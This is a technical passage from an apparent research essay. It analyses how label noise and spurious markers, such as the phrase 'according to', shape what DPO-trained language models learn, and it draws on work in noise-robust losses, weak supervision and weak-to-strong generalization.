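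They checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about AI behavior, with flip rates from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. One set concerned willingness to make "acausal trades", and the model's representations of its two classes were far apart. The other concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and its two classes were about a quarter as far apart. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the well-separated set. These results support the hopeful view that ordinary DPO tolerates a lot of random error when the right answer is easy to distinguish in the model's representations.

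Errors that depend on content do more damage. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, built a flip model from features such as answer length and reversed the labels of the pairs to which it gave a flip probability of at least 80%. Then they trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and measured how often the implicit reward ranked clean test pairs correctly:

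| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68% | 62% | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| Conservative DPO | 67% | 63% | 59% | 57% | 54% |
| Robust DPO | 70% | 66% | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| FA-DPO (their method) | 73% | 67% | 70% | 71% | 71% |

With 40% of the labels reversed, the two corrected losses did about as badly as plain DPO, near or below chance. The effect on the quality of the model's written answers was less clear. DPO's win rate against its starting model was 67% with no added flips and 64% with 40% flipped, with a dip in between. FA-DPO estimates a flip probability for each pair, then trains on the formula for $q$ with that probability in place of a single ε.

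FA-DPO's success here doesn't carry over to a rule that favors longer answers. Xu and colleagues deliberately build the flip model from features that stay the same when the two answers are swapped, such as their average length and the absolute difference in length. The flip model can therefore learn that labels on long pairs are unreliable, but not that the labels favor the longer answer.

Other recent methods try to detect individual bad labels by checking which ones conflict with the policy's preferences. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), with 20% of labels flipped, the detector scored a flipped pair higher than an unmodified one about 73% of the time. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct. In theory, it also recovers an annotator's reliability, but only if the model's preference probabilities are already perfectly calibrated.

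*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) offers the most ambitious guarantee. Its method gives every pair a weight from 1 (trust the label) through ½ (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it), and learns the weights along with the policy. In tests with 10–30% flipped labels, the language model's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose. The paper also proves that even someone who knows the true rewards exactly will misjudge whether a label was flipped 27% of the time when the two answers' rewards differ by 1 nat, given one label per pair and even prior odds. The method doesn't need a fixed flip rate because it assumes that most labels are reliable and that the first DPO fit points in roughly the right direction.

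### The search rule as a judge of correctness

In the search example, the assisted source is right 90% of the time and the unassisted source 60%. The rule prefers the right answer in the 36% of pairs where only the assisted answer is right, and the wrong answer in the 6% where only the unassisted answer is right. The remaining 58% are ties, with both answers right in 54% of pairs and both wrong in 4%. Among the pairs that differ in correctness, the rule picks the wrong answer 6 times in 42, or about 14% of the time, which is a lower error rate than many judges have.

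Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply the analogy directly to a source rule. One of their examples is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. They describe this as class-conditional noise and argue that randomly swapping the order of the answers turns it into noise with a single flip rate. If the assisted answer is always listed first under the search rule, the flip rate is 0% when that answer is better and 100% when it is worse. The weighted average of the two rates is the same 14%.

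This would be exactly right for a learner whose only information about each answer was whether it was correct. At that error rate, the log-odds are capped at log 6, or 1.79 nats, which matches the reward for correctness we computed from the density ratio. The learner would get no information from the ties and would end up preferring correct answers.

A language model also sees the phrase "according to", and then the analogy starts to break. Nishimori and colleagues exclude ties and require both flip rates to be below 50%, a condition that their own GPT-4 example violates. In the search data ties are the majority. A noisy judge of correctness would label them by coin toss, and reversing some of the tosses would leave them at 50–50. The rule's labels on ties are anything but random. In 79% of the ties exactly one answer contains the phrase, and the label favors that answer 99.5% of the time.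 These pairs, about 46% of the dataset, carry information about the marker and none about correctness. (Pairs explicitly labelled as ties can have the opposite effect and reduce reliance on such features, as Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning*.)

The 14% error rate also hides how the errors are distributed. For the pairs that differ in correctness, it depends on where the phrase appears:

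| Which answer has the phrase | Share of all pairs | Rule picks the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right one | 28% | 0.1% |
| Both or neither | 9% | 14% |
| Only the wrong one | 5% | 97% |

This is instance-dependent noise, and the flip rate in the last row is far above one half, the limit that Menon and colleagues require for every example. A learner that fits these labels well will rank the wrong answer higher in that row, however much data it gets. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average flip rate when the rate varies between examples, because the theorem depends on the number of wrong labels. That seems too optimistic for errors like these, which all push the policy towards the same phrase.

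Research on image classifiers already distinguishes this situation from ordinary label noise. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests uniform random flips separately from errors that occur only in minority subgroups and affect up to 60% of their labels. The last row of the table is also a minority subgroup, with a much higher error rate.

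Angluin and Laird's model has a more basic requirement, that the process labelling the examples be separate from the one producing them. Under a source rule, a single process does both. The search tool shapes an answer's text and also determines its label, so text and label are bound to be related. No one makes a correct label first and then corrupts it, and the flip rate measured against the rule is zero.

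A learner may fail to predict a label that the rule assigned as intended, so a failed prediction doesn't necessarily mean the label is noisy. The learner that sees both features predicts 92% of the rule's labels. The rule also labelled the other 8% as intended, but the text of those pairs doesn't reliably show where each answer came from. For example, both answers may be correct and lack the phrase.

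### What the corrections would do to these labels

Suppose the developer measures the 14% error rate on a sample and enters it as ε. Conservative DPO then weakens all of the policy's preferences. If each pair is considered separately, the reward gap for the phrase falls from 5.28 nats to 1.76, and the gap for correctness falls from 1.79 to 1.13. When a wrong answer with the phrase is paired with a right answer without it, the target preference for the wrong answer drops from 97% to 84%. This is some improvement, since the gap for the phrase shrinks proportionally more, but the policy still learns to prefer the wrong answer.

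Robust DPO makes the problem worse. It converts an observed label probability $q$ into an estimate of the clean one, $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. When two answers differ only in correctness, $q$ is 86% and the estimate is correctly 100%. When they differ only in the phrase, $q$ is 99.5% and the estimate is 119%. The estimate exceeds 100% because the method assumes that 14% of labels are random errors, but only 0.5% of the labels for these pairs go against the phrase. No policy can match a probability above 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the policy raises its preference for the phrase.

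Methods that look for individual errors have a similar problem if the policy learns the phrase first. Luo and colleagues begin with an ordinary DPO fit and then reduce the weight of labels that strongly contradict it. Here, those labels belong to the 0.4% of pairs in which only the rejected answer contains the phrase. Reversing them would remove the last evidence against the phrase. The method would not change the nearly 5% of pairs in which the rule chose a wrong answer with the phrase over a right one without it, because those labels match the policy's preferences. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which requires the first fit to be in the right direction.

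A noise-robust loss can correct for label flips that are actually random. If a bug in the developer's script swaps the chosen and rejected answers in 10% of rows, regardless of content, robust DPO with ε = 0.1 removes the bias this introduces. The model then learns what it would have learned from the rule without the bug, including the strong preference for "according to".

### One dataset, two intended properties

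Changing the loss can't fix this if training uses only the rule's labels. Suppose another developer runs the same search rule on the same questions but cares only that answers name their sources. For this developer, the phrase "according to" is a sign of the intended property, and correctness is a side effect of searching. The two datasets are identical, so any training method will produce the same policy from both. Correctness might happen to be easier for a network to learn than the phrase, but that would help only the first developer.

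The noise rate also depends on the developer's purpose. Among the pairs that differ in the relevant property, 14% of the labels are wrong for the first developer and 0.5% for the second. The labels don't show which figure to use. Cross-validation on more pairs from the same rule doesn't help, because it selects whatever best predicts origin.

To tell the two purposes apart, someone has to add information from outside the rule, such as by checking which answers are right.

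## How markers gain weight during DPO training

The search rule's labels fit both correctness and the phrase "according to", so the training process determines how much of each the policy learns. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) calculate this split for a simple kind of policy. They call the intended property "causal" and the markers "spurious". Their calculation uses only averages over the training pairs, so it applies to both a rule's labels and a judge's.

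### From the first step to the equilibrium

The policy is log-linear, meaning each answer has a fixed list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$ and a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \phi(x,y))$. Training changes only the weights $\theta$. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let $\tilde\theta$ be the change in the weights from the reference policy. The margin is then $\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$, and DPO becomes logistic regression on feature differences.

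Every pair starts with the same gradient weight of one half, so the first step changes the feature weights in proportion to $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$, the mean feature difference between chosen and rejected answers. Any feature that is more common in chosen answers gains weight immediately, which is why the phrase initially gains more weight than correctness in the search example.

As margins grow, the gradient weights change. For a small margin $m$, a pair's gradient weight is roughly $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$, which gives

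$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

Training settles where the two terms cancel:

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

The diagonal of Σ holds each feature's mean squared difference. Each off-diagonal entry is a cross-moment, the average product of two features' differences. It is positive if the answer with more of one feature tends to have more of the other.

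Moya and colleagues' main theorem is that, except in special cases, a marker ends up with a nonzero weight if either of two conditions holds. One is mean bias, where the marker is more common on one side of the pairs. The other is leakage, where the marker has a nonzero cross-moment with the property, so weight meant for the property spills over to the marker.

### A worked case with two features

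Take one property and one marker, scaled so that each has a mean squared difference of 1. Their cross-moment is 0.2, and the mean gap is 0.1 for the property and 0.2 for the marker. Writing $\theta_c$ for the property's weight and $\theta_s$ for the marker's, the equilibrium is

$$\theta_c + 0.2\,\theta_s = \frac{0.2}{\beta}, \qquad 0.2\,\theta_c + \theta_s = \frac{0.4}{\beta}.$$

The solution is $\theta_c = 0.125/\beta$ for the property and $\theta_s = 0.375/\beta$ for the marker. The marker's weight is three times the property's, although its mean gap is only twice as large.

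The first gradient step raises the marker's weight twice as much as the property's, and further training widens the ratio to 3 to 1. If the cross-moment were zero, the final weights would be 0.2/β for the property and 0.4/β for the marker. The overlap between the features lowers the property's weight by 0.075/β but the marker's by only 0.025/β. Changing β scales both weights equally, so the ratio stays the same.

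Setting the marker's mean gap to zero isolates the effect of leakage. The property's weight becomes 0.208/β and the marker's becomes −0.042/β, so the policy learns to avoid the marker slightly. Because the two features are positively correlated, we would expect the chosen answers, which are stronger in the property, to have a little more of the marker too. They don't, so the fit gives the marker a negative weight.

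### When a marker gets no weight

If the marker's weight is zero, the first equation in its general form gives $\theta_c = (2/\beta)\,\mu_c/\Sigma_{cc}$. Substituting this into the second leaves one condition:

$$\mu_s = \frac{\Sigma_{cs}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c.$$

The right-hand side is the mean gap expected from the marker's link with the property. In the worked example it is 0.02, a tenth of the marker's actual gap.

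A judge who responds only to the property, even a noisy one, produces this condition systematically and so leaves the marker with no weight at equilibrium. Suppose the judge sees two answers in random order and prefers the first with probability $\tfrac12 + k\,\Delta c$, where $\Delta c$ is the first answer's lead in the property. Averaging over the labels gives mean gaps of $2k\,\Sigma_{cc}$ for the property and $2k\,\Sigma_{cs}$ for the marker, which meet the condition exactly. Moya and colleagues instead treat the condition as an exact cancellation, which would have zero probability for randomly chosen moments.

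One of their simulations fits this account. Its labels depended only on the property features, which were correlated with the markers. The markers' weights rose at first and then drifted down over 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch with their formula to large margins, but we would also expect a rise followed by a decline if the equilibrium weight were zero.

A source rule lacks this protection. Under the search rule, the marker's mean gap is the difference in how often the two sources use the phrase, which need not be related to correctness.

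Even with a perfect judge, the policy can learn to rely on a marker if its features don't fully capture the property. Suppose the judge knows an answer's true quality, but the policy has only two noisy estimates of it: a property feature with error variance 1 and a marker with error variance ¼. The best prediction weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, so the marker gets four times the weight. This is a realistic concern when the property is factual accuracy.

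In their follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues simulate this situation. A hidden quality score determines the label probabilities, and ten property features and ten markers each track it imperfectly. A log-linear policy trained with plain DPO on 1,000 pairs was 86.0% accurate on pairs like those in training and 71.0% accurate on pairs whose markers carried no information about quality. The simulation can vary mean bias and leakage separately, but the reported tests change both together.

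### More data, and harmless markers

With more training pairs, the learned weights get closer to the equilibrium. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. Adding pairs from the same process doesn't change the equilibrium, which depends only on μ and Σ. In the worked case, the 3-to-1 ratio can be estimated more precisely from a larger dataset.

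Curci and colleagues similarly argue that when labels always prefer one fixed model to another, the gap between the two models' habits doesn't average out as the dataset grows. They add that the gap can be large for particular kinds of prompts even if it averages zero overall. For example, the chosen model might use more headings than the rejected one in math answers and fewer in chat. A policy that can tell math from chat can learn both habits.

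Relying on a marker doesn't harm the policy's rankings if the marker stays as informative in use as it was in training. In the worked case, the average margin is 0.0875, of which 0.0125 comes from the property and 0.075 from the marker. If the marker's mean gap disappears after training, the average margin falls to 0.0125, and the marker adds noise to each comparison that is three times as large as the property's typical contribution. If the gap reverses, the average margin is −0.0625, and the policy tends to rank the worse answer higher.

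This analysis assumes that the policy ranks two finished answers. When a policy writes its own answers, it also changes how common the marker is and what it indicates. In the search example, 89% of the training answers that contain "according to" are right, because most of them come from the search tool. The figure drops to 60% among answers written by the learner that responds only to the phrase, so the phrase is no longer good evidence of accuracy once the policy has learned to write it.

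### Plain DPO on a neural network and a language model

Moya and colleagues next tested a small neural network, which has no ready-made list of features. They scrambled the property features and markers by passing them through a fixed random network, then trained a second network on the result with a DPO-style loss. When they reversed the markers' relationship to quality, the trained network ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

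The markers in this test were very strong, though. Each of the ten property features equals the quality score plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. One marker, a "shortcut", appears to be six times the quality score plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. If so, its error in estimating quality is about a thirteenth of the error from averaging all ten property features. Any learner that fits the labels well would rely on such a marker, so we can learn little about weaker markers from this experiment.

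A test with text used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, fine-tuned on 5,000 hotel comparisons. Each prompt describes two hotels and asks which is better for the user. The correct choice depends on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, including lobby size, street number and number of employees, correlated at 0.99 with a hotel's true value in the training data.

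| Relation of the seven details to true value | Accuracy after plain DPO |
|---|---|
| As in training | 92% |
| None | 74% |
| Reversed | 64% |

Accuracy fell by 28 percentage points from the first row to the last. Adding tied pairs with random labels raised both of the lower scores. A model that relied only on the seven markers would have scored close to zero when they were reversed, but this one scored 64%. It must therefore have also used the attributes that matter, even though the markers alone would have predicted nearly every training label. Pretraining may have helped, since the model had already read plenty of text in which travellers prefer cheap, central and highly rated hotels.

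### How far the assumptions stretch

The equilibrium formula requires small margins because it approximates σ with a straight line. The approximation is off by about 0.02 at a margin of 1 and 0.12 at a margin of 2. Typical margins in the worked case are about 0.4, which is small enough. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the formula matched the learned weights in a setting where the largest margins stayed below 1. It did not match them in two settings where the largest margins were higher, although in one of those, multiplying all the predicted weights by a common factor restored the match.

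Source rules can easily produce margins beyond this range. In the search example, we know the exact optimum from the density ratio, so we can check the formula against it:

| | Correctness (nats) | The phrase (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearized formula | 0.39 | 1.86 | 4.8 |
| Exact optimum | 1.79 | 5.28 | 2.9 |

The formula correctly predicts that the phrase gets more weight, but it greatly underestimates both weights and overestimates the ratio of the phrase's weight to the other. Multiplying both predictions by the same factor would not correct that ratio. For strong markers, then, the formula helps predict which features gain weight but estimates the amounts poorly.

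The analysis also assumes that someone has already sorted the features into properties and markers. In the hotel task, the experimenters decided that building age, renovation year and chain tier were markers, although many real travellers would care about all three. In ordinary preference data, length is partly a property and partly a marker.

Real pairs can come close to a correlation of 0.99, though that figure may look artificial. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on only the formatting of answers to math word problems, such as bold text and hash marks. It ranked a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of source models and 100% of the time for another. Moya and colleagues list tests on natural preference data as an important next step.

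### Which features a network learns first

The equilibrium describes the end of training, and real runs often stop sooner. Moya and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work on classifiers in which gradient descent fits easier features first. This can lead to "gradient starvation", where the gradient shrinks once an easy feature accounts for most of the labels, and the model learns harder features slowly. They caution that those theories cover single examples and don't extend directly to pairs.

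In DPO, a pair's gradient weight falls as its margin grows, so learning one feature can slow the learning of another. Suppose that in the search example the policy first learns everything about the phrase and nothing about correctness. In 78% of pairs, only the chosen answer contains the phrase, and the gradient weight of these pairs drops from 50% to about 0.5%. The total push towards correctness falls to 23% of its initial strength, and nearly all of it comes from the one-fifth of pairs in which both answers or neither contain the phrase. The policy can still learn correctness, but a short run may end before it does.

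A feature is also learned faster if the network already represents it strongly. In a log-linear policy, doubling a feature's scale quadruples its initial learning speed, because its weight receives twice the gradient and each unit of weight moves the margin twice as far. The equilibrium preferences don't change. If the policy represents the marker in the worked case twice as strongly as the property, the first step favors the marker by 8 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, but training would still settle at 3 to 1.

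A stock phrase takes up a few tokens and looks the same in every answer, while checking a date requires a particular fact, so DPO probably starts to learn the phrase first. The order could be reversed for a property that the pretrained model already represents clearly, such as whether an answer is in the right language.

### A comparison in which DPO held up

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found much less damage. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine flawed datasets, in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had the flaw. In some datasets, the flaw was an irrelevant word or date that appeared only in correct answers. In others, the training answers covered an unusually narrow range.

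They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers and with KTO, a preference method that can learn from answers marked good or bad individually. These are some of the average accuracies with 10% and then 90% of the data flawed:

| Task and flaw | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, extra word in correct answers | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
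| Arithmetic, all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Questions on a passage, date in correct answers | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Questions on a passage, chosen answer always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |
| Writing under constraints, three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 38.4% → 39.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% |

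DPO's average fell by no more than 3 percentage points on any of the nine datasets, while SFT lost 36 points on one. But SFT was more accurate in most of the passage tests. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task and the flaw, and suggest that comparing pairs helps a model separate right from wrong reasoning in arithmetic.

DPO may have been stable partly because its training was lighter than SFT's. The DPO runs made one pass through the data, while the SFT runs made three with a learning rate nearly seven times as high. The DPO models scored between 28% and 31% on the passage questions in all eight combinations of flaw and dose, which could happen if training had barely changed them. The comparison includes only trained models, so it can't rule this out.

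The tests by Shuieh and colleagues also differ from the hotel task in what they measure. They checked whether answers were correct on a broader range of questions, but didn't reverse the markers or count how often the models used them, so a model that had started adding needless dates to correct answers would have lost no points.

The equilibrium formula suggests another reason the added words and dates had little effect. In those datasets, every pair had a right chosen answer and a wrong rejected one, so correctness differed by the same amount in each pair. The marker's cross-moment with correctness then equals its mean gap, which satisfies the condition for zero weight whether the marker appears in 10% of pairs or 90%. Under the search rule, only 36% of pairs fit this pattern, so correctness alone can't account for the labels and the phrase gains weight.

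## When a model outgrows the rule that labelled its data

Long before DPO, researchers trained classifiers on labels from rules of thumb, a practice they call weak supervision. The classifier often makes fewer mistakes than the rule. If a policy could do the same, the search rule's preference for "according to" would matter less. The classifier experiments show fairly precisely when a classifier outperforms its rule.

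### Rules that check each other

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) replaced hand labelling with labelling functions, short programs that each give an example one of two labels or abstain. To find sentences that link a gene to a disease, one function might look the pair up in a database, while another might use a crude text pattern that covers many more sentences but makes more mistakes.

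Nobody knows the true labels, but the functions' agreement reveals how accurate they are. Ratner and colleagues estimate the accuracies by fitting a probabilistic model to all the outputs. Three functions and two equally common classes are enough to see the idea. Let $\alpha_i$ be the accuracy of function $i$ and $A_{ij}$ the rate at which functions $i$ and $j$ agree. Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their mistakes are independent,

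$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2\alpha_i - 1)(2\alpha_j - 1), \qquad (2\alpha_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

If functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, and all three beat chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. A classifier then trains on the functions' combined labels, weighted by these estimates. On text about genes, drugs and news, this approach scored an average of 2.34 points higher than an earlier method of automatic labelling on F1, which combines precision and recall.

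The calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that for a given true label, a mistake by one function doesn't make a mistake by another more or less likely. Suppose the first two functions are the same 70%-accurate rule written twice, and the third is 90% accurate. The formula estimates the duplicates' accuracy at 100% and the third function's at 66%. Ratner and colleagues let users declare such dependencies, and *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) estimates them from the functions' outputs. But Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that disagreement between sources of labels can't reveal an error that all of them share.

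When only one rule labels the data, we can't estimate its accuracy from the labels alone because we have no other labels to compare them with. If we shuffle the order of the answers in each pair, the search rule picks the first answer half the time, whether its choices are 86% accurate or no better than chance.

Adding a second rule, such as "the longer answer wins", would help only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first rule's. But searching tends to make answers longer, so the two rules would often agree for reasons unrelated to correctness, and both would look more accurate than they are. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) applied data programming to preference pairs, combining several heuristics and keeping the original preference labels for 1–10% of the data.

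### Deleting the words that set the label

The guarantee in *Data Programming* also assumes that once we know the functions' outputs, the text holds no further information about the true label. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) object in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that training a classifier would gain nothing under this assumption. In practice, the text matters a great deal and can help or mislead the classifier.

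*Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (Dong, Wang and Shang, 2023) studied perhaps the simplest rule, which labels a document by the "seed words" it contains. For example, "windows" is a seed word for computing, so a newsgroup post about power windows in cars gets the label "computer". Across six datasets, 11–32% of these labels were wrong. The team trained BERT, an early language model, on the labels and used its confidence to select the half most likely to be correct.

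Selecting labels by the classifier's confidence worked badly because the classifier had relearned the seed words and was confident whenever one appeared. As a control, Dong and colleagues randomly flipped some of the true labels to match the rule's error rate overall and in each class. With those labels, the classifier's confidence was a good guide to which were right. The rule's errors therefore did damage because they depended on the text, not because there were too many of them.

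To fix this, they deleted the seed words from the training documents before training the classifier that selects the labels. On a five-topic version of the 20 Newsgroups dataset, training on all the rule's labels gave 80.1% accuracy, and training on only the correct ones, which requires knowing the true labels, gave 90.6%. Seed deletion gave 86.4%. On New York Times articles with 26 topics, it improved on ordinary confidence-based selection by up to 40 points.

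If nobody knows the seed words, deleting most words at random works about as well. With a deletion rate $p$, $n_s$ seed words and $n_c$ other informative words, the chance of losing every seed word but keeping at least one informative word is

$$p^{n_s}\,(1 - p^{n_c}).$$

For a short news item with one seed word and 27 informative words, deleting 88% of the words at random removes the seed and keeps at least one informative word 85% of the time. Accuracy was clearly worse when random deletion always kept the seeds, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing them.

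Random deletion would be hard to use with DPO. A classifier can train on text with most of its words deleted and then read whole documents, but DPO trains the policy to write the chosen text, so a policy trained on such answers would learn to write fragments. Source rules also have no list of seed words, since an answer's length, layout and tone can all reveal its origin. Dong and colleagues found no significant gain from random deletion when the labels came from overall similarity of meaning instead of particular words.

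### The clean labels behind the gains

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked how much of weak supervision's success comes from clean validation data. These are correctly labelled examples that researchers set aside to choose training settings and decide when to stop. They tested five methods on eight English datasets, starting from the same pretrained model, RoBERTa-base.

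Every method beat the weak labels when the team chose its settings using clean validation data. When the team chose settings at random or using weakly labelled validation data, the methods did little better than the weak labels and sometimes worse.

The clean examples were also more useful for training than for validation. On most of the classification tasks, training directly on 10–20 clean examples per class matched or beat COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods, which used the same examples only for validation. COSINE did better with fewer than five per class. On a harder task, tagging 18 kinds of names in text, direct training needed 400 clean sentences to beat COSINE. That was 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences.

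Training first on the weak labels and then on the clean ones worked as well as the sophisticated methods. But with 50 clean examples per class, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), a reply that uses more realistic tasks, also counts weak supervision as useful only if it beats training on the clean labels alone.

Zhu and colleagues also found that prior knowledge helps a model avoid learning a rule's mistakes. They compared models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million and 100 billion words. Early in training, the model with the most pretraining predicted the true labels better than the weak labels it was trained on, but with further training its predictions moved back towards the rule's. The model with the least pretraining fitted the rule's mistakes from the start.

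### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built an experiment around this effect. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models to stand in for the people. A small "teacher" model learns a task from true labels and then labels new examples. A larger pretrained "student" trains on the teacher's labels. A second copy of the larger model trains on true labels, to show the best result the student could hope for. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

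$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

In one test with image classifiers, the teacher was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap between teacher and ceiling. The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap, but on the preference pairs used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%.

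That last task is closest to DPO, and students trained on it also tended to overfit. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires true labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses the same three-model design for reward models and tests whether gains on one set of preferences hold on another.

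These models are old now, but Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while holding the teacher's accuracy fixed, which bears directly on source rules. In one test, the student was a simple classifier that could see every feature the teacher used. It copied the teacher's mistakes and was barely more accurate than the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's labels with equally accurate ones containing random errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

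In another test, the team mislabelled the longest prompts, and the student learned this pattern much faster than it learned a real teacher's mistakes. Finally, they added a sentence with the teacher's label to each prompt. The student then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without the sentence.

Burns and colleagues tried a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for keeping its own predictions when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and largest student, it raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the prompt included the label, recovery was only about 5%. The method depends on the student's predictions being better than the labels. If a policy has already learned to favor "according to", the loss would presumably strengthen that preference.

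### Why a student fails to copy a mistake

Lang and colleagues use film reviews to explain how a student model can correct its teacher. In their example, the teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if it appears less often. The rule leaves all other reviews unlabelled. A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words, but it then learns nothing about the unlabelled reviews.

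They then trained a simple classifier, the student, on vectors from SentenceBERT, a model that represents a text's meaning. On negative reviews that the rule covered, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%, so the student improved on the rule only for negative reviews. On reviews the rule had left unlabelled, the student was wrong on 16% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones, much better than guessing.

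The explanation rests on what Lang and colleagues call expansion. A wrongly labelled review usually has close paraphrases that the rule labels correctly. If the student treats paraphrases alike, it can't fit the wrong label without also getting those neighbors wrong. Let α be the rule's error rate on a class, and let $c$ measure how widely the correctly labelled reviews connect to the wrongly labelled ones. If the student never changes its prediction under paraphrase, and fits the labels well enough for the theorem to apply, then

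$$\text{error against the truth} \;\le\; \text{error against the rule} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

With $c = 0$, this gives no useful bound. With $c = 1$, a student that disagrees with the rule exactly as often as the rule is wrong has a true error rate of at most α/2. The measured values were about 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, which fits the results.

Li and Cai work out exactly how much of a teacher's error a student inherits when the student is linear in its features. A student that projects the teacher's labels onto its features inherits all of the error that those features can express and none of the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Even unlimited unlabelled data can't always show which case applies, but a modest number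 of clean labels can.

Other theories also need something to stop the student from copying the teacher completely. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarizes them as assuming that the student has more capacity than the teacher, trains under stronger regularization, or stops early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the teacher's confidence should match its accuracy. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong labels can derail a student entirely when the data change, and tries to learn which labels to trust. A source rule labels every pair with the same certainty, so its confidence gives no indication of which labels are wrong.

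### When the data contain a misleading pattern

None of this theory deals directly with markers. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) use examples of images whose background usually predicts the answer, such as cows in pastures and camels in deserts. Images that break this pattern form a minority group, which makes up a share $\eta_\ell$ of the teacher's training data and a share $\eta_u$ of the images that the teacher labels for the student.

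In the regression model, the student always outperforms its teacher if the two shares, $\eta_u$ and $\eta_\ell$, are equal and there are enough labels. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink in proportion to $(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$, and the student can be worse than its teacher even with unlimited labels.

Experiments on four image benchmarks showed the same trend. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, the student improved on it less when given a more balanced set of images. A biased teacher probably makes most of its mistakes on minority images, so adding more of these images also adds wrong labels, even though balanced data usually help against spurious patterns. A developer who collects more varied prompts but labels them with the same flawed rule might have a similar problem.

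Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the labels less. This beat ordinary training in 67 of 70 comparisons, with average relative gains of 4–12% depending on the dataset. Dong and colleagues found the opposite with seed words, where high confidence mostly meant that a seed word was present.

The search rule looks more like the seed-word case. If the policy fits the labels well, every pair in the half it is most confident about will have "according to" in exactly one answer. Retraining on only that half would remove the pairs where the phrase doesn't help distinguish the answers, and those pairs best isolate correctness.

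### What carries over to the search rule

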